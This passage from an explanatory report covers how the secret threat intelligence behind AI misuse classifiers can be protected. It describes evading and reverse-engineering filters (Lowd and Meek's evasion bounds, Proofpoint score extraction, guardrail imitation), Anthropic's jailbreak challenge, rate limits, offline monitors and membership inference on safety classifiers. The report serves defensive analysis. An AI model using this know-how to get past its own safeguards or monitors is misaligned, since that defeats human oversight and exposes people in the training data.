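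I(*S*; *C*) ≤ I(*S*; *M*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing the material can lose information about the secret but can't add any. The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it depends only on what the agency released and not on how hard the classifier is to study.

The agency's feedback belongs in *M* too. If an expert tells Anthropic that an innocent-looking prompt is concerning, the correction may hint at something classified, so officials need to review corrections as carefully as the list itself. They also have to consider what a specialist could infer from the whole list, since an unexpected topic may make a reader wonder why it is there.

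The drawback is that the classifier can't use anything the agency held back, just as a general rule against fake delivery messages doesn't help single out the parcel group.

The same omission weakens the test. If the NNSA knows of a warning sign it could not share, Anthropic can't train the classifier to recognise it or write test prompts about it. The 94.8% is therefore the detection rate for the kinds of conversation the agency was willing to describe. Only people with access to the classified information could measure what the classifier misses beyond that, and Anthropic's announcement includes no such measurement.

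Nuclear security experts have also raised the concern that secrecy in their sector makes it hard for AI companies to understand how harm might occur, design good tests or decide what level of risk is too high, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). The forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, held workshops in 2025 on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian nuclear facilities. The workshops avoided part of the difficulty by leaving out weapons development. Anthropic's classifier deals with weapons development, so the company has to rely heavily on the NNSA's judgement about what belongs on the list.

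The experts also considered access to high-quality nuclear material a bigger obstacle than knowledge for an attacker seeking a nuclear weapon. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that strengthening security at facilities may do more good than concentrating on what AI models can do. If that is right, even a perfect classifier would remove only a small part of the risk. A classifier could still be worth having. The Forum includes classifiers among the possible safeguards, and Anthropic argues that nuclear conversations are rare but the stakes are high. But a detection rate measures how well the classifier recognises conversations, and doesn't show how much safer it makes people.

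### Hash lists, which hide the images

Companies that look for images of child sexual abuse can say openly what they are looking for, but they can't share the images as examples without harming the children again. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has therefore computed hashes of such images since 2015 and shares the hashes with companies and the police.

Computing this short fingerprint discards nearly all the information in the file, so nobody can rebuild the picture from the hash. A company can compute the hash of each upload, check it against the list, and block a known image without viewing, storing or sharing the original.

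An ordinary hash stops matching an image after a trivial edit, so the IWF also uses PhotoDNA, a type of hash that still matches an image after someone resizes, crops or recolours it. Some of the hashes come from images in a British government database that have never appeared online, so companies may be able to stop those images before they spread.

Companies can use a hash list without seeing the images, although the people who build it must see them. The list can detect only images that somebody has already found and assessed, while a trained classifier can also detect new material that resembles its training data. A hash protects an image well partly because a photograph contains too much detail for anyone to guess, so shorter, more predictable content gets much less protection.

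### How Germany's secret list became public

The German agency for protecting young people from harmful media publishes the titles of the books, films and games on its list, but it keeps the listed web addresses secret so that nobody can use them to find the content it wants to restrict. It supplies many of the addresses to makers of filter software for families, and search engines have agreed to leave listed addresses out of their results.

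Germany keeps parts of its list of media harmful to minors unusually secret. Members of parliament asked to see the list so that they could avoid linking to anything on it, but parliament's research service concluded in *Zugang zu den nicht öffentlichen Teilen der Liste jugendgefährdender Medien* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021) that the law gave them no right to do so. In 2013 a court in Cologne had already refused a freedom-of-information request, reasoning that the addresses could reach children once anyone outside the agency that keeps the list had them, whatever the applicant's intentions. The agency did offer to check individual links for the members without showing them the list.

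The filter makers received a file of hashed addresses for the listed sites whose providers were based abroad, which gave them much more than individual answers. In 2014 an anonymous person recovered more than 3,000 of the addresses and published them in plain text, as Techdirt's *German Government Tries To Censor Publication Of Its List Of Censored Websites* (2014) reported. The hashes gave weak protection because an outsider may already know or be able to guess a web address, unlike a photograph.

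Only 50–60% of the domains on the published list still offered the questionable content. Some entries had mistakes that kept them from blocking anything. Others affected legitimate businesses, such as the sales listings of Discogs, an online music database, and a start-up whose photo app now used the address of a former pornography site. Concealing a list from a filter's operators also keeps them from correcting it, and these filter makers would have struggled to spot the errors because they had only the hashes.

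A German media regulator then tried to make the list secret again. It contacted the company hosting the leaked list and threatened the news site netzpolitik.org with a criminal complaint, according to the site's article *BPjM-Leak*. The host and the leaker took the list down for the time being, but a copy remained at the Internet Archive. The agency couldn't remedy the leak the way a company changes a leaked password, because it had no control over the addresses of other people's websites.

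### SecureDNA, which hides both sides of the comparison

SecureDNA is a free system for checking orders of custom-made DNA. Researchers buy this DNA from specialist manufacturers, who need to refuse unauthorised orders for dangerous viruses and toxins. An order may be a trade secret, and the list of hazards may be sensitive too, especially if it includes a threat that the public doesn't yet know about. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how to compare an order with the list without exposing either. SecureDNA's designers also planned for list entries that people can guess.

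Ordinary hashes would fail here for the same reason as in Germany. A keyed hash is safer because its result depends on a secret key, and nobody can test guesses without it. But if the manufacturer and the operator of the hazard database both had the key, each could test guesses about the other's data. SecureDNA therefore gives the key to a third party, a keyserver, which helps the manufacturer compute the hash without learning the input.

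Cryptographers have a standard way to do this with exponents. The manufacturer converts a piece of the order into a number *m*, picks a random number *b*, and sends *m*ᵇ to the keyserver. The keyserver raises this to the power of its key *k* and returns *m*ᵇᵏ. The manufacturer knows *b*, so it can undo that step, which leaves *m*ᵏ, the keyed hash. Working out an unknown exponent is practically impossible in the number system they use, so the keyserver sees only a random-looking number and the manufacturer doesn't learn the key.

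The hazard database contains entries in the same form, so its operator can look up *m*ᵏ and report a match without knowing what the order or the matching entry contains.

The keyserver also limits how many hashes it will help compute, based on the most DNA that customers could plausibly order. This makes large-scale guessing infeasible. The German agency had no such protection, because anyone with the hashed file could test guesses privately, as often as they liked.

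A thief who stole the key would remove that protection, so SecureDNA splits the key into shares held by several servers. In one arrangement Baum and colleagues describe, any three of five servers can compute a hash together, but two learn nothing about the key. The servers regularly replace their shares, so a thief would have to break into three of them between one replacement and the next.

SecureDNA is designed so that nobody needs to know the complete list of hazards. A scientist who discovers a new threat can add it without revealing it to the database operator, the keyservers or the other contributors. This was still largely unrealized when the researchers described the system, because every hazard in the database was then public. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues later found weaknesses in the engineering around SecureDNA's cryptography, though they did not break the cryptography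 itself (*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, 2025). The developers have since fixed the main weakness.

Private matching also makes testing easier. Baum and colleagues screened more than 150,000 pieces of DNA that customers in the United States, Europe and China had ordered, without exposing the confidential orders. Over 99% passed, and the researchers found no random false alarms, because everything the system would have refused was closely related to a listed hazard. This is much stronger evidence about false positives than Anthropic could get from about 80 invented prompts.

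### Which of these protections a trained classifier can offer

The designs differ in what they hide from the people who build a detector, the people who operate it and the people it screens.

| Design | What the builder sees | What the operator sees | What the person screened can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear classifier | The list that the NNSA released, but not the classified facts | The same, since Anthropic is also the builder | Any visible reaction to their own conversations |
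| Hashes of abuse images | The images | Hashes only | Whether the company blocks an upload |
| Germany's web list | The addresses | Hashes, which gave weak protection | Which sites are missing from results or blocked by a filter |
| SecureDNA | Each contributor's own entries | Keyed hashes only | Whether an order matches and, for public hazards, which one |

SecureDNA hides the most, but developers can't simply apply its method to a trained classifier. The system works because its designers listed hazards and their predicted variants in advance, which turned a biological question into a search for exact matches. Nobody can list every way a person might ask for help with a weapon, which is why companies train classifiers. A whole classifier can, in principle, run on data that its operator can't read, but this takes far more computing power than a table lookup. It would also do little for an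 AI company's users, because the company's main model has to read their conversations to answer them.

Private matching could still protect the parts of threat intelligence that consist of fixed items. A phone company with a list of fraudulent web addresses could let an AI company check whether any of them appear in its users' conversations. The AI company would learn about the matches but not the rest of the list, and the phone company would not need to see any conversations. The same approach would work for payment card numbers and file hashes. It would help little with detecting attackers' methods or habits, which can appear in many different forms.

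For such secrets, the main way to protect a trained classifier's source material is the one the NNSA used, leaving out the most sensitive facts. Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can influence a model, can help protect individual training examples, but it isn't meant to hide the general pattern the classifier detects. The facts the NNSA withheld are safe from Anthropic, from a thief and from every user. Anthropic can see the list the NNSA released, and how well that list is hidden from users depends on what they can work out from the classifier's reactions.

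## What does a deployed filter reveal through its responses?

Users can learn far more about a filter from a company that explains every block than from one that closes an account three weeks later without giving a reason.

### How much each kind of response discloses

Information theory offers a rough way to compare how much different responses reveal. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so rarer events carry more. If a filter blocks half of all biology questions, a block on a biology question carries one bit. Anthropic's improved system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused one harmless query in 2,000, so a refusal at that rate carries about 11 bits. If such a precise filter blocks an ordinary-looking message, the sender has good reason to wonder what was special about it.

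A filter that returns a score reveals information even when it lets the message through. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places can take 101 values and carry up to 6.7 bits on average, and one with four decimal places can carry up to 13.3. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average. Much of this information may be things the user already knows, such as that the company objects to fraud.

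The table ranks responses by how much they disclose about what a classifier detects, starting with the most.

| Response | What the user can learn from it |
|---|---|
| An explanation | The reason for the block, in words |
| A score | How strongly the classifier reacted, even to messages it allowed |
| A specific error message | That a separate filter acted, and perhaps which one |
| A generic refusal | That either a filter or the model itself objected |
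| A later ban | That something in the account's history was unacceptable |
| A silent flag | Nothing, until someone acts on it |

The order would be different if the company's main secret were an investigation. A ban would then be near the top, because the group would learn from it that someone has noticed the account, while a score may come from an automated system applied to every account.

An outsider can easily confuse the middle rows. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems' security, points out that an error code or an explanation reveals a filter's presence, while a generic refusal may look like the model's own. Disguising blocks this way leaves honest users unable to tell whether to rephrase a question, complain or give up. Companies' obligations to those users are a separate problem, but they limit how vague a response can reasonably be.

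### What an attacker needs to learn

An attacker doesn't need to understand all of a filter to get past it. Lowd and Meek (2005) turned this into a formal problem in *Adversarial Learning*, using spam filters as their main example.

In their model, a classifier *c* labels each message *x* as harmful, *c*(*x*) = 1, or harmless, *c*(*x*) = 0. The attacker can submit messages and see the labels, and starts with one example of each kind. There is also a message *x*\* that the attacker would ideally like to send, such as the most persuasive version of a sales pitch. Every departure from it has a cost:

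*a*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ\*|

Here *x*ᵢ is one feature of the message, such as whether a certain word appears, and *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing that feature. Removing the product's name from an advert would cost more than removing most other words. The attacker wants the cheapest message that the classifier allows, whose cost is

MAC(*c*, *a*) = min *a*(*x*) over all *x* with *c*(*x*) = 0

Lowd and Meek asked when an attacker can reach the minimal adversarial cost (MAC), or come close to it, with a polynomial number of queries, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For 1,000 features, the square is a million queries, which a computer could manage, while a number that doubled with each feature would be out of reach.

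They proved that linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold, are vulnerable. If the features are continuous quantities, an attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the classifier. If each feature is simply present or absent and all changes count equally, an attacker can always evade it with at most twice as many changes as necessary. For example, if the parcel-fraud group needed to change at least five words to disguise its text message, it could always find a disguise with at most ten changes.

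Lowd and Meek also proved that when each feature is either present or absent, working out whether a given feature can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. The parcel group might therefore get its message through without finding out which of its habits the filter had learned. This is a worst-case result, though, and the task may be much easier for particular filters.

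Lowd and Meek tested the theory on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Between 16% and 28% of the simulated attacker's runs never got started, because it was allowed to change only words in the body of the email. In more than half of the remaining runs, it disguised the spam by changing at most 17% more words than necessary, and in the worst run it changed 50% more. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could use, and one run took nearly 6.5 million.

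The proofs don't carry over directly to language models' classifiers. Some activation probes are linear too, but their features are a language model's internal states, which a user can influence only indirectly by choosing words. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that, even for spam, it was an idealisation to assume an attacker could construct any message at will. Their definition of success still applies, because attackers care about finding an acceptable message with acceptable trade-offs.

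### The Proofpoint scores

Proofpoint's email filter for companies wrote spam scores into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide, and outsiders could sometimes see the scores. Researchers used them to build an imitation of the spam classifier, a technique called model extraction. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, links the case to a 2019 talk at DerbyCon, a security conference.

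In March 2020 the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, added an entry for the case. According to that entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an attacker could use insights from the imitation to write malicious emails that received better scores.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10 (low). The company said the researchers had modelled an intermediate score that the product didn't use directly to block anything, and that the engine behind it detected spam, not malware. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient.

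Proofpoint had a commercial reason to play the problem down, and some of its arguments are stronger than others. An intermediate score still helps an attacker if it tends to rise and fall with the final decision. Frequent updates protect the filter only if they change the behaviour that the attacker's imitation has learned. Scoring each recipient separately is a better defence, because an imitation based on one person's mail may predict little about how the filter treats another's.

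Proofpoint advised customers to configure the product so that it no longer caused bounce messages containing the scores. Customers could also remove the header, which the company said would not affect filtering. However, some used the header to see how the product had scored their mail, and they would lose that information.

### Coarser scores, noisy scores and no scores

Hiding or blurring scores makes model extraction harder, but researchers have repeatedly found that it doesn't prevent extraction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) showed this for simple models offered as online services. Rounding scores to two or three decimal places weakened the attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks that used only labels. Label-only attacks also succeeded, though *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that they need up to 100 times as many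 queries.

Defenses also worked poorly in later work on larger models. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) found that an attacker could use labels alone to imitate text classifiers built on BERT, an early language model from Google. Adding noise to the scores protected the classifiers only when it severely damaged their accuracy, and in one case smoothing the scores produced a better imitation than leaving them alone. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) replaced each score with the midpoint of a range, so that anything from 0.5 up to 0.7 became 0.6. For Amazon's image-recognition service, this made the imitation only 1.68% less faithful on average.

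Chatbot filters don't normally show users a score, but *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports close imitations of the ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 filters, each made for less than $85 in usage fees.

For services that do return scores, *Caliber* (2026) offers a more controlled way of adding noise. The provider decides how much accuracy to give up, and the method works out how much noise that allows for the model in question. Noise that averages zero fades when someone averages repeated answers, but slowly. After *n* answers, its typical size falls from σ to

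σ / √*n*

so cutting the noise to a tenth takes 100 times as many queries. *Caliber* proves a lower bound on this extra cost. The provider's honest customers pay too, because their scores become less accurate.

This kind of noise would be a poor fit for a misuse classifier that only blocks or allows, because the company would have to reverse some decisions at random. In the earlier example of a million conversations, reversing 1% of the decisions would wrongly block about 10,000 harmless conversations, ten times as many as the classifier wrongly flagged on its own.

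### What Anthropic's public challenge measured

The number of queries in an experiment is a poor measure of how hard a person would find it to get past a modern classifier. Anthropic gathered some evidence on that difficulty by inviting the public to attack an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers. Participants had to obtain detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and a grader gave them feedback on their attempts.

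According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), four of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question managed all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and they averaged 50. One question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. The last question took at least three hours of active work, even after a participant had answered the other seven.

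These figures suggest that feedback was valuable. A real attacker has no grader, and a non-expert may not recognise an answer that is wrong or incomplete. In that respect the challenge was easier than a real attack. But only four people finished, so their average is imprecise, and many of the other 335 may have lost interest before they ran out of ideas.

Anthropic also stresses that the participants attacked earlier classifiers, not the ones it deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and tuned to produce fewer false positives, and the company warned that they might be less robust. The challenge measured only whether people could get past a filter, so a successful participant might still know very little about the filter's training examples.

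Anthropic used the 50-hour average to think about rewards. It pays up to $26,000 to people who report a method that works across a whole category of dangerous questions, or up to $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. This makes reporting a weakness more attractive than keeping quiet, at least for people who would take the money. Anthropic also runs its monitoring classifiers on these testers' traffic to check whether it would have noticed them.

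### When a refusal points to a software flaw

A refusal can reveal something about the blocked answer as well as about the filter. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described what it calls "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery". According to CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, the safeguards that keep AI models from helping attackers can also give defenders signs of problems to interpret and act on.

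This finding comes from a vendor, but it has a plausible explanation. If a classifier blocks an answer that describes a serious flaw in a program, the block may indicate that the flaw exists, even though the user never sees the description. This indication is unreliable because a classifier may also react to harmless security vocabulary.

Attackers could notice the same refusals. A company could hide the signal by refusing every request in the category, whatever the model had found, but it would then refuse the defenders' requests too.

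### Limits on repeated attempts

Adversarial probing usually takes many attempts, so a company can slow it by limiting how many each user gets, but an attacker can weaken that limit by using several accounts. The hardest typical case in Lowd and Meek's results took 261,000 queries. With a limit of 1,000 messages a day per account, sending that many would take almost nine months from one account, or 11 days from 24 accounts.

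Attackers do use accounts on this scale. *Caliber* cites Anthropic's report of coordinated campaigns that made more than 16 million requests from about 24,000 accounts to copy Claude's abilities. This averages about 670 requests per account, which a busy programmer's software could easily exceed. The campaigns targeted the main model, not its classifiers, but campaigns to copy the classifiers would be just as hard to limit.

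A limit on attempts also does little to stop a patient person. The hardest question in Anthropic's challenge took participants at least 40 rounds of feedback, and a limit low enough to prevent 40 attempts would make a chatbot almost useless.

Counting blocked messages seems more promising, because honest users rarely see a block. If a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless message in 2,000, a user who sends 1,000 of them would get half a block on average, so ten would look extremely suspicious. But some honest users are blocked more often than others. When Fable 5's classifiers stopped almost all questions about biology, a biologist could have had ten blocks in a morning. Companies therefore need to consider a user's occupation or let people in affected fields apply for an exemption, as Anthropic does for some customers after checking them manually.

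Automated attacks are easier to separate from honest use. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) notes that they can set off so many flags that monitoring across requests may detect the attacks.

### Linking requests and accounts

To enforce a limit against a group, a company has to work out which accounts belong together. It can link them by indicators such as payment cards and internet addresses, or by similar requests. *Caliber* describes blocking suspicious accounts as difficult at the scale of a commercial service and argues for altering the responses instead.

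Linking can hurt bystanders. If 200 students share a university's internet address and one of them is probing the filter, a company that treats the address as proof of a connection will punish 199 innocent people. Linking also requires the company to keep identifying details long enough to compare them, which reduces every user's privacy.

Linking accounts can also leak information. If a company closes 30 of an owner's 40 accounts on the same afternoon, the owner learns which accounts it had connected and can compare them with the ten still open to look for what the 30 had in common. The company could obscure the connection by closing only some of the accounts it has linked, but the rest would continue to operate.

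A classifier can also link requests by similarity, which in principle lets it use earlier attempts as evidence against a later one. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) concludes that grouping similar requests is not enough to stop attackers who keep refining their attempts. Monitoring whole conversations can also perform poorly. In an audit by *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), one such monitor caught 12.11% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 15.1% of harmless conversations.

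### Monitoring that users can't see

Besides denying users immediate feedback, offline monitoring can use better classifiers because nobody is waiting for an answer. Anthropic's report makes this point about the company's offline classifiers, which look for successful attacks that the faster ones missed.

One measured approach watches for changes in a classifier's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared recent scores with a sample of normal ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

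*D* = max |*F*(*s*) − *F*₀(*s*)|

*F*(*s*) is the share of recent messages with a score of *s* or less, and *F*₀(*s*) is the same share in the normal sample. *D* is the largest gap between the two at any score. If 98% of messages normally score 0.5 or less, but only 70% of the last 100 do, then *D* is at least 0.28. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a limit set in advance.

In Leong's tests, the monitor correctly detected 86.8% of the changes, after an average of about 40 messages. These changes were stark, mostly from harmless prompts to harmful ones, and Leong does not present them as a test of whether the classifier had become less accurate. On more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless the monitor was recalibrated for that traffic. At a large company, one person's probing would disappear among millions of other messages, so the company would have to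 monitor accounts or linked groups separately. Many of these would have too few messages to compare.

Leong also tested a second classifier as a check on the first, since an attacker who tunes a message to one classifier may not fool another. Of 49 altered prompts that the main classifier wrongly scored as safe, Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 37, or 75.5%. The best single alternative flagged 93.9%. GPT-4o mini, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, flagged 83.7% of 49 altered prompts and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 7,000 wrong flags.

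The attacks in these tests used the main classifier's inner workings, which ordinary users can't see. When an attacker could account for both classifiers, both gave low scores to 11 of 20 prompts. A second classifier is therefore more useful if users never see its responses, which is an argument for running it offline.

Hidden monitors can fail without anyone noticing. Leong found that three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced no valid scores in 100 attempts when they had only 16 tokens for their reasoning and answer combined. The software recorded a default score each time. Users would soon find out if a visible filter stopped working, but a company has to test an offline monitor to know that it still works.

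### Delayed enforcement and retraining

Delay makes it harder for an attacker to tell which message triggered a response. If a company blocks a message at once, the sender knows which one was responsible. If the company instead closes the account after 1,000 messages, the sender would need about 10 more bits of information to identify the message responsible, even assuming there was only one.

This secrecy leads to harm that the company could have prevented. If the parcel group defrauds 40 people a day with the chatbot's help, waiting 30 days to close its accounts allows 1,200 more frauds. Delay makes more sense when an attacker needs help for a long time. In its analysis of weapons risks, Anthropic assumes that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which gives offline monitoring time to work. Anthropic says its protection is weaker if a small amount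 of help is enough, because nobody can take back an answer after the user has read it.

Companies can also retrain a filter so that what attackers have learned about it goes out of date. Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether the knowledge that defeats a classifier would be of any use after retraining. Anthropic tested something close to this with about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

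Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deployment could add days. The new classifier also wrongly blocked more requests, with the false-positive rate on one set of difficult biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably reduce this rate by adding harmless examples of advanced biology.

Fast retraining can also tip off an attacker whose method suddenly stops working. Releasing many changes together on a fixed schedule makes the attacker less certain of the cause, but leaves the known weakness open until the next release.

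## Can training examples be recovered from a classifier?

An attacker who gets a message past the parcel classifier learns something about what it detects, but not whose records the company used to train it. The victims and ordinary customers in those records cannot protect the model, and they would probably never hear that someone had attacked it.

Attacks that could expose a classifier's training examples differ in what they need and reveal. Membership inference only tests whether a text the attacker already has was in the training data. Text reconstruction tries to recover words in the training data that the attacker hasn't seen. Model inversion usually recovers what is typical of examples with a certain label, and the result may not match any single record.

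| Attack | What the attacker starts with | Access to the classifier | What success would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The whole text | Usually its scores | That the company trained on this text |
| Text reconstruction | Part of the text, or its general subject | Usually a complete copy | Missing words, or the gist |
| Model inversion | A label, or some facts about a person | Its scores or a complete copy | What is typical of that label, or a missing fact |

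### Model inversion, from drug doses to faces

Model inversion got its name from research on warfarin, a blood thinner. An attacker with access to a dosing model and some facts about a patient could predict a genetic marker that the patient might want to keep private. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended the idea to surveys and photographs.

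One target was a published model built from a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether people had cheated on a partner. The attacker knew a person's other answers and tried to infer this one. With a complete copy of the model, the attack was right about everyone it identified as having admitted to cheating, but it found only 21.1% of those who had. With queries alone, 85.7% of its identifications were right, but this fell to 38.8% on a much larger survey that asked about pornography. The attack was far less precise for people whose answers were not in the training data, so taking part in the survey had put respondents at risk.

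Fredrikson and colleagues trained three face-recognition models on 40 people and tried to produce a picture of each person from the name alone. People hired online then looked for that person in a line-up of five. They picked the right face up to 87% of the time when the picture came from the simplest model, and less often when it came from the other two.

The attack on the simplest model also worked without a copy of it, as long as the model returned precise scores. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 stopped the attack from producing a recognisable face. But Fredrikson and colleagues didn't try to adapt the attack to rounded scores, so they tested the defence only against an attacker who didn't know about it.

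Later researchers questioned how much such pictures reveal about the training data. According to *GAMIN* (2019), the output is usually an average of a label's features, not a training image. Averaging did little to hide anyone in the 2015 experiment because each label stood for one person, with seven similar training photographs. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) objects more generally that the inferred features describe everyone with the label, not just those in the training data, unless the label has no other members. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) warns that an attacker may recover a meaningless prototype and mistake it for something sensitive.

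The attacks have also improved. Jia reports in *The Secret Revealer* that earlier attempts on neural networks had produced unconvincing results, and presents a method that inverted deep networks with high success rates. But a survey, *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), concludes that attackers usually recover representative examples, attributes or a subset of the training data rather than all of it.

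A misuse classifier's "harmful" label may cover thousands of unrelated people, and an average of their messages would identify none of them. This is more reassuring for victims than for investigators. If a company trains a classifier on one campaign, as Anthropic may have done with its "tailored classifier" for extortion, the label is closer to one in a face-recognition model, where each label stands for a single person. An average of the parcel group's messages would show the routine that investigators want to keep secret.

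### Getting the words back

Text is harder to recover than a face because a few wrong words can spoil a sentence, while a photograph with some wrong pixels is still recognisable. There are also more possibilities to choose from, since a pixel takes one of 256 values, while a token in a language model can be any of more than 30,000 (Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar, *Text Revealer*, 2022).

Zhang and colleagues attacked classifiers that sorted short messages by emotion and Yelp reviews by star rating. They assumed the attacker had a complete copy of the classifier and a large collection of similar public text. On the reviews, their method recovered 84% of the words in the private data, not counting very common ones. A text generator that had seen only the public reviews and never used the classifier recovered 73%, because most of the words were ones people generally use in reviews.

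The best reconstructions that Zhang and colleagues print give the gist of a message but not its wording. For example, the attack reconstructed "blessed amazed and yes very excited" as "blessed and grateful for the amazing new life". The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The review classifier was right about 95% of the reviews it had trained on but only 64% of others, a sign that it had memorised a great deal (overfitting). A company is unlikely to deploy a misuse classifier with such a gap.

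In *Deconstructing Classifiers*, Elmahdy and Salem (2023) planted invented sentences in a classifier's training data, such as one giving a social security number, and tried to recover the exact word missing from each. Their attack considered up to 50 times fewer candidates than an exhaustive search, but it needed a complete copy of the classifier and every other word of the sentence.

Elmahdy and Salem explain why training text is harder to recover from classifiers than from chatbots. A chatbot learns to predict each word from the words before it, so it may store a whole sequence. A classifier learns only to predict the label, and its training doesn't reward it for predicting which word comes next.

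Short, predictable details are more vulnerable than sentences. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) compares finding an unknown record by trial and error to guessing a cryptographic key, which becomes infeasible at around 64 bits. A ten-digit phone number has only about 33 bits. A thief with a copy of the parcel classifier could in principle try all ten billion numbers, but this would work only if the classifier's output differed for the right one. The company can easily remove the risk by replacing every phone number with the same placeholder before training. The classifier can still detect that a message contains a phone number, and it rarely needs the specific digits.

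### Why ambiguous examples are the most exposed

Membership inference tries to determine only whether a given example was in the training data, which reveals less than reconstruction, but it has worked with less access to the model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defined it for attackers who can only query a model. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they trained on. Shokri and colleagues used such differences to attack models trained on commercial services from Google and Amazon, including with data on hospital stays, where a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive.

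A misuse classifier's training data is sensitive in the same way. An outsider who learns that the data includes a certain conversation also learns that the company kept it, and perhaps that someone labelled it harmful.

The most relevant study is *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, by Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026). They built classifiers from three of Meta's open Llama models and one of Google's open Gemma models, using five public datasets. Some classifiers judged single messages and others longer conversations. One kind looked for signs of emotional distress across several of a user's conversations.

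Earlier attacks tested whether all kinds of examples were in the training data. Hughes and colleagues concentrated on the examples that are hardest to classify, and the parcel group shows why this helps. Suppose one of the group's messages demands a fee and links to an obviously fake courier site. Any decent classifier would label it harmful with high confidence, whether or not it had been trained on the message. Another message politely asks for a delivery notice in six languages, as a real courier might. A classifier that hadn't been trained on this message would have low confidence in its label. If the company's classifier labels it harmful with high confidence, the most likely explanation is that it memorised the message and its label.

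According to the paper's abstract, the attack identified 19% of the conversations that the distress classifier had flagged, at a 5% false-positive rate. That was 3.5 times as many as the best earlier methods alone. A false positive here is a conversation that the attack wrongly identifies as training data.

These figures are hard to trace in the detailed results. An appendix table of results without the new targeting already lists 18.9% for one of the four models on the distress data. If 19% is 3.5 times the earlier result, that result was about 5.4%. This is barely better than guessing, because picking 5% of all conversations at random would find about 5% of the training examples. The comparison may therefore be with a weaker attack than the abstract suggests.

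The benefit of targeting ambiguous examples is clearer in the study's main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the attack ranks a random training example above a random one from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When Hughes and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, targeting raised the AUC by 0.12 to 0.16 for examples labelled safe and by 0.04 to 0.08 for those labelled unsafe. When they retrained the whole model, the gains were 0.02 to 0.13 for safe examples and 0.08 to 0.18 for unsafe ones.

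Retraining the whole model also made untargeted attacks on the single-message classifiers much more effective. At the same 5% false-positive rate, an untargeted attack found 49.1% of the smallest model's training examples after full retraining, compared with 14.3% when only the added parameters were trained. This suggests that small classifiers such as activation probes memorise less, but the study did not test one.

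Exposure also varied with the kind of harm. The AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.73 for controversial topics across the four models and peaked at 0.74 for hate speech. It was closer to chance for financial crime, drug abuse and privacy violations, at 0.55 to 0.69. Hughes and colleagues suggest that subjective categories leak more because more of their examples are ambiguous.

Threat intelligence consists largely of cases that look innocent until an investigator adds context, such as ordinary web programming by a North Korean worker with a false identity. Investigators also look for cases that existing classifiers missed. Training sets built from these cases are therefore full of the sort of example that this attack exposes most, even in categories where the harm is clearer, such as fraud and hacking.

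### What the experiment assumed

No public study appears to have tested membership inference, or any other attack on training data, against a classifier trained on threat intelligence. Hughes and colleagues took their distress data from crowdsourced support dialogues and therapy transcripts, and they describe their longer conversations as synthetic. They used no records of real attackers. Anyone applying their results to a company's misuse classifier would need to check three assumptions.

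The attacker already had the candidate texts. A stranger who wants to know whether a particular person confided in a chatbot rarely has the exact conversation, but a criminal group has a complete record of its own conversations. The attack is therefore least practical against victims and most practical for the people the investigators are watching, who could use it to learn that the company has noticed them.

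The attacker also saw probability scores, which chatbot filters don't normally show. Hiding the scores stops attacks that depend on them, but Li and Zhang studied leakage that remains when a model reveals only its label (*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, 2021).

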